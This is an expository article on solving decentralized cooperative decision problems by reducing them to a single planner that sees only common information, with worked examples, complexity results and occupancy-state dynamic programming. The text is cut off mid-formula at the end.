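# Common-information coordinator reductions for decentralized cooperative decision problems

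## Teams whose members know different things

In a decentralized cooperative decision problem, several agents, which may be people, robots or programs, work for a single shared payoff while each acts on information that the others lack. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) gives space rovers, sensor networks and transmitters on a shared radio channel as examples. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) traces the field to Marschak and Radner's work on organisations and Witsenhausen's on control systems. A common-information coordinator reduction is a method for solving such problems that replaces the agents with one fictitious planner, who sees only what all of them know and gives each agent a rule for using whatever else that agent learns.

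### Two rescuers and two doors

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives an example small enough to compute by hand. A victim is trapped behind the left or right door with equal probability. Each of two rescuers hears a private signal that indicates the victim's door with probability 0.8. They cannot talk, and each must enter one door. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the empty one. If they split up, the team receives a penalty, say −20.

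Suppose the first rescuer's signal points right, so she gives the right-hand door a probability of 0.8. If her partner always enters on the left, whatever he hears, then going right guarantees a split, worth −20, while going left is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. She should go left, against her own evidence. If her partner follows his signal instead, going right is worth −0.4 on average and going left −13.6, so she should go right. Her best action changes only because his rule does, and his best rule depends on hers in the same way, so neither can choose a rule without considering the other's.

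An *action* is a choice open to an agent, and the *reward* is the number the team receives after all agents have acted. In a problem with several steps, the team tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The *world state* is the part of the surroundings that affects the reward and what happens next; here it is the victim's door. A *policy* gives one agent an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. Each rescuer has only four policies: always left, always right, follow the signal, or do the opposite. A *joint policy* is one policy for each agent, evaluated together.

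Garrido-Merchán enumerates all sixteen joint policies. With a penalty of −20, the best value is 0, which the rescuers get by ignoring their signals and both entering the same fixed door. Following the signals gives −0.4. With a penalty of −2, following the signals is the best plan and gives 5.36. Someone who saw both signals and directed both rescuers would get 6.0 whatever the penalty, because they would never split the rescuers up. The signals are equally good in both cases, so whether the rescuers should use them depends on the size of the penalty.

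*Common information* is what every agent knows at a given time and knows that the others know. For the rescuers, it consists of the odds, the accuracy of the signals and the payoffs. *Private information* is what an agent knows beyond that, here its own signal. If both rescuers happen to hear "left", they know the same thing, but it remains private because neither can be sure the other heard it. Problems differ in how much information becomes common. Mahajan and Mannan describe, for example, delayed sharing, in which each agent learns the others' observations and actions *k* steps late, so everything older than the delay is common and only information from the last *k* steps stays private.

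### One agent: a belief in place of a history

Uncertainty about the world is manageable when there is only one agent. The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which one agent acts in a world whose state it sees only in part. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by finite sets of states, actions and observations together with three functions:

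- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s,a)$, the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

The agent never sees $s$ itself. It has to act on its history of actions and observations, which gets longer at every step.

A *belief* is a probability distribution over what is hidden, given what the agent has observed. When an agent with belief $b$ takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

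$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a single rescuer works alone and can listen more than once before moving. The victim stays put, so the sum changes nothing. She starts at 0.5 for the left door. After one "left" signal her belief is

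$$\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}=0.8,$$

and a second "left" raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Had the second signal been "right", she would have been back at 0.5, and a third signal of "left" would have returned her to 0.8. So a rescuer who has heard left, right, left is in the same position as one who has heard left once. Remembering the order of the signals would not help her choose a door.

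This holds for every POMDP. The current belief is enough to predict the reward and the next observation for each action, and the next belief follows from the current one, the action and the observation. Such a summary is called a sufficient statistic. The agent can therefore treat its belief as the state of a new, fully observed problem and solve it by *dynamic programming*, which finds the best action for every belief at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. Mahajan and Mannan point out that this works only if expected future reward, given the belief and the plan from here on, does not depend on the policy the agent used earlier. This is true for a single agent with a perfect memory.

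### Two agents: why the same step fails

A decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, has several agents with one shared reward who act on separate observations. Each agent has its own set of actions and its own set of observations. The next state and the reward depend on the actions of all of them, and each sees only its own part of what the environment reveals. In the version that Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, set out, planning happens in one place beforehand, with the whole model to hand. The agents then carry out their policies separately, and each knows the joint policy and its own history but nothing of what the others have seen. The value of a joint policy $\pi$ is

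$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(s_0,a_0)+R(s_1,a_1)+\dots+R(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})\big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ now stands for the actions of all agents at that step, and $h$ is the horizon, the number of steps. The average runs over the possible starting states, weighted by their known probabilities, and over all that chance decides afterwards. The agents gain nothing by randomising, since Oliehoek and colleagues prove that at least one deterministic joint policy is optimal.

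Anyone with all the observations could compute a belief from them exactly as before, but no agent has them all during execution. Each agent can still compute a private belief about the world, but that belief is not enough to choose an action. In the rescue example, the first rescuer's belief was 0.8 in both cases, yet her best action differed. She needs a joint distribution over the victim's door and her partner's signal. After she hears "right", the probability is 0.64 that the victim is on the right and her partner also heard "right", 0.16 that the victim is on the right and he heard "left", 0.16 that the victim is on the left and he heard "left", and 0.04 that the victim is on the left and he heard "right". She must also know his rule to work out what he would do after each signal.

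The problem gets harder over several steps. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) describes how an agent can use Bayes' rule to learn from a partner's actions, provided it already knows the partner's policy. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) adds that each agent needs beliefs about the others' private information, which keeps growing. The partner is also reasoning about the agent, so an agent that tries to model its partner fully ends up with beliefs about the partner's beliefs about its own beliefs, without end. The condition that lets dynamic programming work for a single agent also fails. Mahajan and Mannan explain that, from one agent's position, expected future reward depends on the whole team's past and future policies. An agent therefore cannot choose the best action for each of its beliefs until the others' rules are fixed.

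### How hard the joint problem is

Trying every joint policy is still possible, but practical only for short horizons. In the decentralized tiger problem, a standard test case, two agents stand before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. At each step each agent may open either door or listen, and when both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. With a horizon of three, a deterministic policy for one agent specifies an action for each of seven possible sequences of sounds (one empty, two of length one and four of length two). Each agent therefore has $3^7$ = 2,187 policies, which gives about 4.8 million joint policies. With a horizon of four there are about $2\times10^{14}$. The count is doubly exponential in the horizon, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

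No method can avoid enough of this work to solve every case efficiently, though a cleverer one might avoid most of it. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved this limit in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000, reissued 2013). They showed that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy worth at least some threshold $K$, with a horizon shorter than the number of states, is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents from two upwards. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a machine could check a correctly guessed solution in exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem belongs to this class and is as hard as anything in it.

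Their proof starts from a tiling puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The task is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill an *n*-by-*n* grid so that all neighbours match. The number *n* is written in binary, so a short input can describe an enormous grid. Bernstein and his co-authors built a Dec-POMDP in which the environment draws two grid positions at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its position. The team receives 0 if the two answers follow the matching rules and −1 if they break one. An agent's policy assigns a tile to every position in the grid, and the team can achieve an expected reward of 0 exactly when a valid tiling exists.

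No algorithm solves all finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs in time polynomial in the size of their description, because NEXP is provably larger than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If NEXP is also larger than deterministic exponential time, as most complexity theorists believe, then the worst cases take more than exponential time. The corresponding problem for a single agent is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and known algorithms solve it in at most exponential time.

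In a longer 2002 paper with the same title, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed that the problem is NEXP-hard for two agents even when their combined observations would reveal the state completely. Dividing the team's observations between two members is therefore enough to make the problem this hard.

These are worst-case results, and problems with special structure can be much easier. But the results limit what a reduction to a single agent can achieve. A fast translation of every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of similar size would place all of NEXP inside PSPACE, which almost nobody expects. Bernstein et al. concluded in 2000 that researchers should stop looking for easy reductions of this kind. The coordinator reduction is exact but not easy in their sense, because the planner must choose among so many rules.

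### Best responses and the joint optimum

There is a tempting way around the joint search. Fix the policy of every agent but one, and the remaining agent faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes the others' private histories. The solution is that agent's *best response*, the policy that does best against fixed policies of the others. One could then fix this new policy, improve the next agent's, and carry on in turn until nobody can do better alone. The trouble is where this can stop. Take two agents who each choose A or B and receive the same payoff:

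| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: A** | 0 | −5 |
| **First agent: B** | −5 | 10 |

If both agents play A, the team gets 0, and either agent who switches alone lowers that to −5. The two choices are best responses to each other, so changing one agent's choice at a time cannot improve the payoff, which is 10 points short of the best the team could get. A joint optimum is always a set of mutual best responses, because a policy is not optimal if one agent could raise the shared payoff alone. The converse is false, even though the agents have no conflict of interest. Garrido-Merchán uses a table of this form to show that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

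The rescuers can get stuck in the same way. With the penalty at −20, each rescuer's best response to a partner who follows his signal is to follow his own, yet the pair then earns −0.4 when it could earn 0. They also have two optimal plans, one in which both always go left and one in which both always go right. A rescuer trained on one plan and a partner trained on the other would split up every time and score −20, although each is following half of an optimal plan. Someone therefore has to choose the two strategies together.

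### A planner who chooses rules

The fictitious planner, called the *coordinator*, makes that choice. It sees only the common information, so in the rescue task it sees neither signal and cannot tell anyone which door to enter. It can, however, choose a *prescription* for each rescuer, a rule that maps the rescuer's private information to an action. Before either signal arrives, it can evaluate all sixteen pairs of prescriptions and pick the best. The rescuers then apply their rules to the signals they receive. If the agents share nothing along the way, the coordinator can fix every rule in advance, keeping track of its earlier choices through a distribution called an occupancy state. If some observations become common, it can use them to choose new rules. The same construction covers assistance games, in which a human knows the shared reward and a robot does not. The number of prescriptions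 can make the coordinator's problem large even when each agent has few observations and actions. With four possible private observations and three actions, each agent has $3^4$ = 81 prescriptions, so for two agents the coordinator must compare 6,561 pairs at a single step.

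## Planning without observations, from Witsenhausen to occupancy states

The simplest coordinator observes nothing during play, so it fixes every rule in advance. Control theorists call it the designer. Witsenhausen gave the approach its general form in *A standard form for sequential stochastic control* (1973), forty years before Dec-POMDP researchers published their own version.

### Witsenhausen's standard form

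The method applies to any team whose decisions come in an order fixed beforehand. Yüksel (2018), in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, restates it with a separate agent for each decision. A pilot who makes five decisions therefore counts as five agents, even if she remembers everything. Simultaneous decisions can be listed in either order, because neither agent sees what the other has done.

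Let $\omega$ stand for everything that chance will decide, from the starting state to the noise in the last observation. It is like a sealed list of dice rolls, all made before play. Once $\omega$ is fixed, what agent $t$ observes depends only on $\omega$ and on the actions before its own:

$$y_t=\eta_t(\omega,u_1,\dots,u_{t-1}),\qquad u_t=\gamma_t(y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the observation, $u_t$ the action and $\gamma_t$ the agent's rule. After the last of $N$ decisions the team receives a payoff $r(\omega,u_1,\dots,u_N)$. (Yüksel writes it as a cost to minimize, which changes only the sign.)

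Let $x_t=(\omega,u_1,\dots,u_{t-1})$ be the sealed list together with the actions so far. Then $x_{t+1}=(x_t,\gamma_t(\eta_t(x_t)))$. This step is deterministic given $x_t$ and $\gamma_t$, because $\omega$ already contains all the randomness.

The designer does not know $\omega$, so it cannot follow $x_t$ itself. It does know the distribution of $x_t$, written $\mu_t$, because it knows the odds and has chosen the rules. Choosing $\gamma_t$ moves the probability of each $x_t$ to the $x_{t+1}$ that the rule produces, which gives a new distribution $\mu_{t+1}=F_t(\mu_t,\gamma_t)$. Nothing that happens during play can alter this calculation, since the designer sees none of it. The distribution is therefore the state of a new problem with one decision-maker and no randomness, and the designer can solve it by dynamic programming:

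$$V_{N+1}(\mu)=\sum_x \mu(x)\,r(x),\qquad V_t(\mu)=\max_{\gamma_t}V_{t+1}\big(F_t(\mu,\gamma_t)\big)$$

Each maximum is over functions from observations to actions, whereas an ordinary dynamic program maximizes over actions. The designer must choose before the agent observes anything, and if it chose a single action, the agent could not use its observation. Mahajan and Mannan argue that any dynamic program that finds the best policies for all agents at once must optimize over functions in this way. The maximization can be large, because an agent with $m$ possible observations and $k$ actions has $k^m$ such functions.

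In the earlier example with two rescuers, $\omega$ consists of the victim's door and the two signals. The designer has four possible rules for the first rescuer and finds the best rule for the second in response to each. Suppose the penalty for splitting up is −20. If the first rescuer always enters on the left, the second should too, and the pair earns 0. The same holds for the right. If she follows her signal, he should follow his, and they earn −0.4. If she does the opposite of her signal, he should do the opposite of his, and they earn −12.4. So $V_2$ takes the values 0, 0, −0.4 and −12.4 at the four distributions the first rule can produce, and the designer picks one of the two rules that always use the same door.

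Witsenhausen's own theorem gives a necessary condition for an optimal plan. The earlier rules determine the distribution $\mu_t$, and the later rules determine the value of each outcome of decision $t$. In an optimal plan, every rule is the best one given that distribution and those values. A plan can meet this condition without being optimal, as when two rescuers both follow their signals. The recursion avoids such plans because it computes a value for every distribution that the earlier rules could have produced, including those that the final plan never reaches.

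Witsenhausen noted that the recursion is always well defined when the sets of actions and observations are finite. Yüksel points out that with continuous sets, the functions $V_t$ may be too irregular for the next step to be well defined. Witsenhausen left open both this problem and the question of whether an optimal plan exists. Yüksel solves the first by choosing a different state, which contains the agents' observations and actions and only the part of $\omega$ that enters the payoff directly. The Dec-POMDP version makes a similar change.

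### The occupancy state

A Dec-POMDP specifies the probability of each transition and observation, so its planner can account for randomness one step at a time, without needing the whole list $\omega$ from the start. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues built a planning problem on this basis in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (2013), and their longer 2016 article of the same title contains the full proofs. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a POMDP whose state is visible.

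Write $\theta$ for a joint history, the record of all agents' actions and observations so far. Write $d_t$ for the joint rule at step $t$, which consists of one prescription for each agent. A prescription can use only that agent's part of $\theta$. If the world starts with distribution $b_0$, the *occupancy state* at step $t$ is

$$\xi_t(s,\theta)=\Pr(s_t=s,\ \theta_t=\theta\mid b_0,d_0,\dots,d_{t-1}).$$

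It is the distribution over world states and joint histories that results from the rules chosen so far. No observation appears after the bar.

To find the next occupancy state, consider what has to happen for the world to end up in $s'$ with joint history $(\theta,a,o)$. The world must have been in some state $s$ with history $\theta$. The joint rule must select $a$ after $\theta$. Then $a$ must lead from $s$ to $s'$ and produce the observations $o$. Multiplying these probabilities and summing over the unknown $s$ gives

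$$\xi_{t+1}(s',(\theta,a,o))=\mathbf 1[d_t(\theta)=a]\;O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,\xi_t(s,\theta),$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the joint rule selects $a$ after $\theta$ and 0 if it does not. Apart from that term, this is the numerator of the belief update for a single agent. The division is missing because the planner has not seen $o$. It keeps every possible $o$, each with its own probability.

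The expected reward for using joint rule $d_t$ is an average over the same distribution:

$$R(\xi_t,d_t)=\sum_{s,\theta}\xi_t(s,\theta)\,R(s,d_t(\theta))$$

Both formulas depend on the earlier rules only through $\xi_t$. If two different sequences of rules lead to the same occupancy state, the same continuation is best for both, and the planner needs to find it only once. Writing $P(\xi,d)$ for the updated occupancy state and $h$ for the horizon, the planner solves

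$$V_t(\xi)=\max_{d}\big[R(\xi,d)+V_{t+1}(P(\xi,d))\big],\qquad V_h(\xi)=0.$$

The sum of $R(\xi_t,d_t)$ along a sequence of joint rules equals the expected total reward of the joint policy made of those rules, so an optimal solution to the planner's problem is an optimal joint policy for the original Dec-POMDP.

No agent has to observe the occupancy state during play. Before anyone moves, the planner can compute $\xi_0,\xi_1,\xi_2,\ldots$ from the model and candidate rules, choose the rules, and then discard the distributions. Each agent follows its own rules using only its own history. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, describe the planner's problem as a "non-observable and deterministic" decision process. Although the rules are fixed in advance, they can prescribe different actions after different observations.

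An occupancy state combines the beliefs that would follow from every possible joint history, weighted by how likely each history is. By contrast, an agent must keep updating a belief with what it actually sees. If some data became common during play, the planner could split the occupancy state into one distribution for each possible public record. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) uses this decomposition for games between two opponents.

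### The tiger problem by hand

For the decentralized tiger problem described earlier, Dibangoye and colleagues give these team rewards:

| | Other agent listens | Other agent opens treasure door | Other agent opens tiger door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Listen** | −2 | 9 | −101 |
| **Open treasure door** | 9 | 20 | −100 |
| **Open tiger door** | −101 | −100 | −50 |

If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is and their listening accuracy is 0.85, as before. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door, and what the agents hear at that step carries no information about its location.

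At the start the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Suppose both agents listen. With the tiger on the left, both hear correctly with probability 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.36125. The first hears correctly and the second wrongly with probability 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.06375, and the reverse case has the same probability. Both hear wrongly with probability 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.01125. The other tiger position mirrors these numbers, so the occupancy state has eight entries:

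| Tiger | Both hear left | First left, second right | First right, second left | Both hear right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 0.36125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.01125 |
| **Right** | 0.01125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.36125 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, so the planner is as unsure about the tiger's location as it was before, although an agent who has heard "left" now gives the left-hand door a probability of 0.85. The planner has gained a table of how the agents' private information will correlate with the tiger's location and between agents.

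Opening a door at the first step would have led to a different table, with 0.125 in all eight places. Eight of the nine pairs of first actions open at least one door, and all eight lead to this same table if it lists only what the agents have heard. Dibangoye and colleagues credit Oliehoek with proving, also in 2013, that a planner can leave out the actions when the rules are deterministic. An agent's past actions then follow from its rules and observations, so recording them adds no information.

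Each agent now has one private observation with two possible values, and three actions, so it has $3^2$ = 9 prescriptions. The planner must compare 9 × 9 = 81 joint rules. Consider the one in which each agent opens the door opposite the sound. Both find the treasure with probability 0.7225, they open different doors with probability 0.255, and both find the tiger with probability 0.0225. The expected reward is

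$$0.7225\times20-0.255\times100-0.0225\times50=-12.175.$$

Some of the other joint rules do better:

| First agent | Second agent | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always listens | Always listens | −2.00 |
| Always listens | Opens the right-hand door after "left", otherwise listens | −4.75 |
| Opens the right-hand door after "left", otherwise listens | Same rule | −5.81 |
| Always listens | Opens the door opposite the sound | −7.50 |
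| Opens the door opposite the sound | Same rule | −12.18 |

None of the 81 beats listening again, because one sound is too weak as evidence to justify risking the tiger. When every entry in the table is 0.125, the sounds carry no information, and listening is again best at −2. Listening is also better than opening a door before any sound is heard, since the best way to open one is for both agents to open the same door, which yields −15 in expectation. The optimal plan for a horizon of two is therefore to listen twice, for a total of −4.

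With a third step, the second round of listening is worthwhile. After another update, each agent has four possible sequences of sounds, and the occupancy state has 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 entries. For instance, the probability that the tiger is on the left and both agents have heard "left" twice is 0.36125 × 0.7225, or about 0.261. Counting as before, there are 81 prescriptions per agent and 6,561 joint rules. Under one of these rules, each agent opens the door opposite the sounds if its two sounds agree, and listens if they conflict. For a given tiger position, an agent using this rule opens the treasure door with probability 0.7225, listens with probability 0.255 and opens the tiger's door with probability 0.0225. The two agents' sounds are independent given the tiger's position, so the planner can multiply these probabilities and weight the six kinds of outcome by their rewards. The expected reward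 is 9.19 for the last step and 5.19 for the whole plan.

After three rounds of listening, each agent would have $3^8$ = 6,561 prescriptions, which makes about 43 million joint rules. The occupancy state lets the planner avoid solving the same remaining problem twice, but it does not reduce the number of rules at each step.

### Why the value is piecewise linear and convex

Even with few rules, there are infinitely many possible distributions, so a planner cannot store a separate value for each one. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that it does not have to, because the optimal value has a simple shape. A small case shows what the shape is. Suppose one step remains, nobody has heard anything, and the tiger is on the left with probability $p$. If both agents listen, they get −2. If both open the right-hand door, they get $20p-50(1-p)=70p-50$, and if both open the left-hand door, they get $20-70p$.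 No other pair of actions is ever best. The optimal value is

$$\max(-2,\ 70p-50,\ 20-70p),$$

which is flat between about 0.31 and 0.69 and rises in a straight line towards 20 on each side.

The general argument is much the same. Fix the joint rules for all remaining steps. Every combination of world state and joint history then has some expected total reward, $\beta(s,\theta)$, which does not depend on how likely the combination is. The value of following those rules from occupancy state $\xi$ is the average $\sum_{s,\theta}\xi(s,\theta)\beta(s,\theta)$, a linear function of $\xi$. There are finitely many sequences of deterministic joint rules, so there are finitely many such lists $\beta$. The best value is the largest of the averages:

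$$V_t(\xi)=\max_{\beta\in\Lambda_t}\sum_{s,\theta}\xi(s,\theta)\,\beta(s,\theta)$$

The planner can build the set $\Lambda_t$ backwards from the last step. For each joint rule at step $t$ and each list for step $t+1$, it adds the immediate reward to the expected later reward to get a new list for step $t$.

Convexity means that the value at a mixture of two occupancy states is never higher than the average of their separate values. This is because a planner who has only the mixture must use one set of rules for both states, rather than choosing rules to suit the real one. In the small case, the value at $p=0.5$ is −2, but a planner told where the tiger was would get 20 every time.

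This shape is useful for computation because results at one occupancy state bound the value at others. Any list $\beta$ gives a lower bound on the value everywhere, since the planner can always follow the rules behind it. Known values at several occupancy states give an upper bound at any mixture of them. Algorithms for single-agent POMDPs work by tightening these two bounds, and Dibangoye and colleagues adapted one of these algorithms to solve test problems with longer horizons than earlier exact methods could. They note that Oliehoek's 2013 work had a comparably compact state but no proof of convexity.

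Linearity also simplifies the choice of a rule for one agent at a time. Once a list $\beta$ for the next step and the other agent's rule for this one are fixed, the expected total is a sum with one term for each of the agent's private histories, so the planner can choose the best action for each history separately. With four histories and three actions, that takes twelve evaluations instead of 81. This does not work for both agents together, because the best action for one depends on the other's rule. Peralez and colleagues therefore have the planner choose the agents' rules in turn, as in Witsenhausen's ordering, with the first agent's rule recorded in the state before the planner chooses the second's. They prove that this loses no optimality and reduces the work in one update from doubly exponential to polynomial, but the planner has more steps, one for each agent at each moment of play.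 The worst cases presumably stay hard, since the number of occupancy states and lists can still grow very rapidly.

### Merging equivalent histories

The occupancy state grows with every observation, but some of what it records makes no difference to what an agent should do. Histories that the chosen rules make impossible can go at once. Others can be merged. Dibangoye and colleagues call two private histories of an agent equivalent at $\xi$ if they give the same probabilities for the world state and the other agents' histories:

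$$\Pr(s,\theta^{-i}\mid\theta^i,\xi)=\Pr(s,\theta^{-i}\mid\hat\theta^i,\xi)\quad\text{for all } s,\theta^{-i}$$

Here $\theta^i$ and $\hat\theta^i$ are the two histories of agent $i$, and $\theta^{-i}$ is a history of the others.

Merging such histories does not lower the value of the optimal plan. Suppose an optimal plan had the agent continue differently after two such histories. The agent faces the same odds in both cases, so any given continuation has the same expected value after either history. The planner can therefore pick a continuation that is at least as good as the other and use it after both histories.

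After two rounds of listening in the tiger problem, "left, right" and "right, left" are equivalent. After either sequence, an agent assigns probability 0.5 to the tiger being on each side and the same probabilities to what its partner has heard. That leaves three groups for each agent: two lefts, two rights, and one of each. The occupancy state shrinks from 32 entries to 18, the prescriptions per agent from 81 to 27, and the joint rules from 6,561 to 729. After ten rounds, each agent has 1,024 possible sequences but only eleven groups, because only the number of lefts matters, so the occupancy state needs 242 entries instead of about 2.1 million.

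Two histories can't be merged just because they give an agent the same belief about the tiger. Suppose that after the first sound the first agent had instead opened the right-hand door if she heard "left" and listened if she heard "right", while her partner listened throughout. If her sounds were "left, right", she opened a door in between and the tiger has moved, so her partner's sounds are unrelated to where it is now. If they were "right, left", nobody opened a door, and his sounds are still evidence of where the tiger is. She gives each door a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but she should expect her partner's next action to match the tiger's position only in the second, so the planner has to keep the two histories separate.

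Whether two histories are equivalent therefore depends on the rules chosen so far, so the planner has to check again as it goes. For each pair, it compares probabilities for every world state and every possible history of the other agents. To save work, Dibangoye and colleagues also use a stricter test, which merges equivalent histories only if their actions and observations match over a fixed number of recent steps. Those steps then help identify a history's group. The stricter test produces more groups than necessary, but finding them takes less computation.

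In some problems, agents can ignore almost all of their history and still act optimally. Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec (2012), in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search*, studied teams in which each agent sees its own part of the world exactly and no agent's actions affect another's part. In their example, two robots try to meet on an eight-by-eight grid, and each knows only its own position. A robot's past positions give it no information about where the other has been, so an optimal rule needs only its current position. The occupancy state reduces to a distribution over pairs of positions, with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries however long the robots have been moving. Even so, each robot has $5^{64}$ possible prescriptions at every step, because it can stay put or move in four directions from each of the 64 positions.

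## The common-information theorem

A planner who observes nothing has to write rules for every situation in advance. If the agents have some observations in common, a planner who waits for those observations has fewer rules to compare. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012; journal version 2013), Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis used this idea to prove a theorem for a large class of teams. They start with a one-step problem.

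Two controllers (the control-theory word for agents) see a common bit. Each also sees a private bit and then chooses one of two actions. A strategy gives an action for each of the four combinations of common and private bit, so each controller has $2^4$ = 16 strategies and the team has 16 × 16 = 256 strategy pairs to try.

Now let a coordinator look at the common bit first. It needs only a prescription for each controller, which maps the private bit to an action. There are $2^2$ = 4 of these per controller and 16 pairs. The coordinator finds the best pair for a common bit of 0 and, separately, the best pair for a common bit of 1, which takes 16 + 16 = 32 evaluations. It can treat the two cases separately because the expected payoff is a sum of two terms,

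$$\Pr(0)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}\mid 0]+\Pr(1)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}\mid 1],$$

and the prescriptions for one value of the bit affect only one term. No strategy is lost. Each of the 256 strategy pairs consists of one prescription pair for 0 and one for 1, and the coordinator has considered all of them.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2014), in *The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control*, add a second step, at which each controller receives a new common bit and a new private bit and still remembers the old ones. There are now $2^{40}$ joint strategies, about 1.1 trillion. At the second step the coordinator may face four different public records and 16 different pairs of earlier prescriptions. In each case it compares 256 new pairs, which makes 4 × 16 × 256 = 16,384 evaluations, plus 32 for the first step. (The chapter's general formula leaves out the factor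 of 16 and would give 1,056, but its figure of $2^{14}$ for this example includes it.)

The count includes the earlier prescriptions because they determined what the controllers did after each private bit. With more steps, the list of records and past prescriptions would soon become unmanageable, so the theorem replaces it with a belief.

### Private memory and shared memory

The general model gives each agent three sources of information at step $t$. Agent $i$ has a new private observation $o_t^i$, a local memory $m_t^i$ that holds some of its own past observations and actions, and access to a shared memory $c_t$ that every agent can read. It acts on all three:

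$$a_t^i=g_t^i(o_t^i,m_t^i,c_t)$$

After acting, the agent copies some of its private data, $z_t^i$, into the shared memory. It may keep or forget the rest. Writing $z_t$ for everything that the agents add at step $t$,

$$c_{t+1}=(c_t,z_t),\qquad m_{t+1}^i\subseteq\{m_t^i,o_t^i,a_t^i\}\setminus z_t^i.$$

Both memories start empty. A protocol fixed in advance determines which items each agent copies and which it keeps. An agent therefore cannot decide during play to reveal extra information, although it can choose an action that others will later see. Local memory can lose entries, but shared memory only grows. The world state $s_t$ changes as in any Dec-POMDP, each observation depends on the current state and on independent noise, and all sets are finite.

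Different protocols give the sharing patterns that control theorists had previously studied one at a time:

| Pattern | Shared memory at step *t* | Private information at step *t* |
|---|---|---|
| **Delayed sharing** | All observations and actions up to step *t* − *k* | The agent's own observations and actions since then |
| **Periodic sharing** | Everything up to the latest exchange | The agent's own observations and actions since the exchange |
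| **Control sharing** | All past actions | All of the agent's own observations |
| **No sharing** | Nothing | Whatever the agent remembers |

Nayyar and colleagues also allow an observation that all agents receive at the same moment. The coordinator then sees it too, and the proof barely changes.

### The proof in five stages

*Stage 1* sets up the coordinated system. The coordinator reads the shared memory, remembers its own earlier prescriptions, and chooses a prescription for every agent:

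$$\gamma_t=(\gamma_t^1,\dots,\gamma_t^n)=d_t(c_t,\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_{t-1})$$

Each agent then applies its prescription to its private information, $a_t^i=\gamma_t^i(o_t^i,m_t^i)$, and makes no other decision. The functions $d_t$ together form the coordination strategy.

*Stage 2* shows that the coordinator faces a POMDP. The hidden state is

$$x_t=(s_t,o_t,m_t),$$

the world state together with the private observations and local memories of all agents. The coordinator's action is $\gamma_t$, and its next observation is $z_t$, the data that the agents add to the shared memory. For this to be a POMDP, $x_t$ and $\gamma_t$ must contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. They do. Applying the prescriptions to the private information in $x_t$ gives every agent's action. The actions and the world state give the reward, and the protocol then gives $z_t$ and the new local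 memories. Only fresh noise remains, and it is independent of the past.

This step would fail if agents could copy entries from the shared memory back into their local memories. The next local memories would then also depend on $c_t$, so the hidden state would have to include the whole shared record and would grow at every step.

*Stage 3* solves the POMDP by the standard method. The coordinator's belief, the *common-information belief*, is

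$$b_t(x)=\Pr(x_t=x\mid c_t,\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_{t-1}).$$

Let $z(x,\gamma)$ be the data that the agents would share if the hidden state were $x$ and they followed $\gamma$. When the coordinator has prescribed $\gamma_t$ and sees $z_t$, its new belief is

$$b_{t+1}(x')=\frac{\sum_x \Pr(x'\mid x,\gamma_t)\;\mathbf 1[z(x,\gamma_t)=z_t]\;b_t(x)}{\sum_x \mathbf 1[z(x,\gamma_t)=z_t]\;b_t(x)}.$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the prescriptions would have produced the observed data in hidden state $x$, and 0 otherwise. The coordinator therefore assigns zero probability to every hidden state inconsistent with the data, rescales the remaining probabilities, and moves them forward one step.

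Write $F(b,\gamma,z)$ for this update, $\gamma(x)$ for the joint action that $\gamma$ produces in hidden state $x$, and $h$ for the number of steps. The dynamic program is

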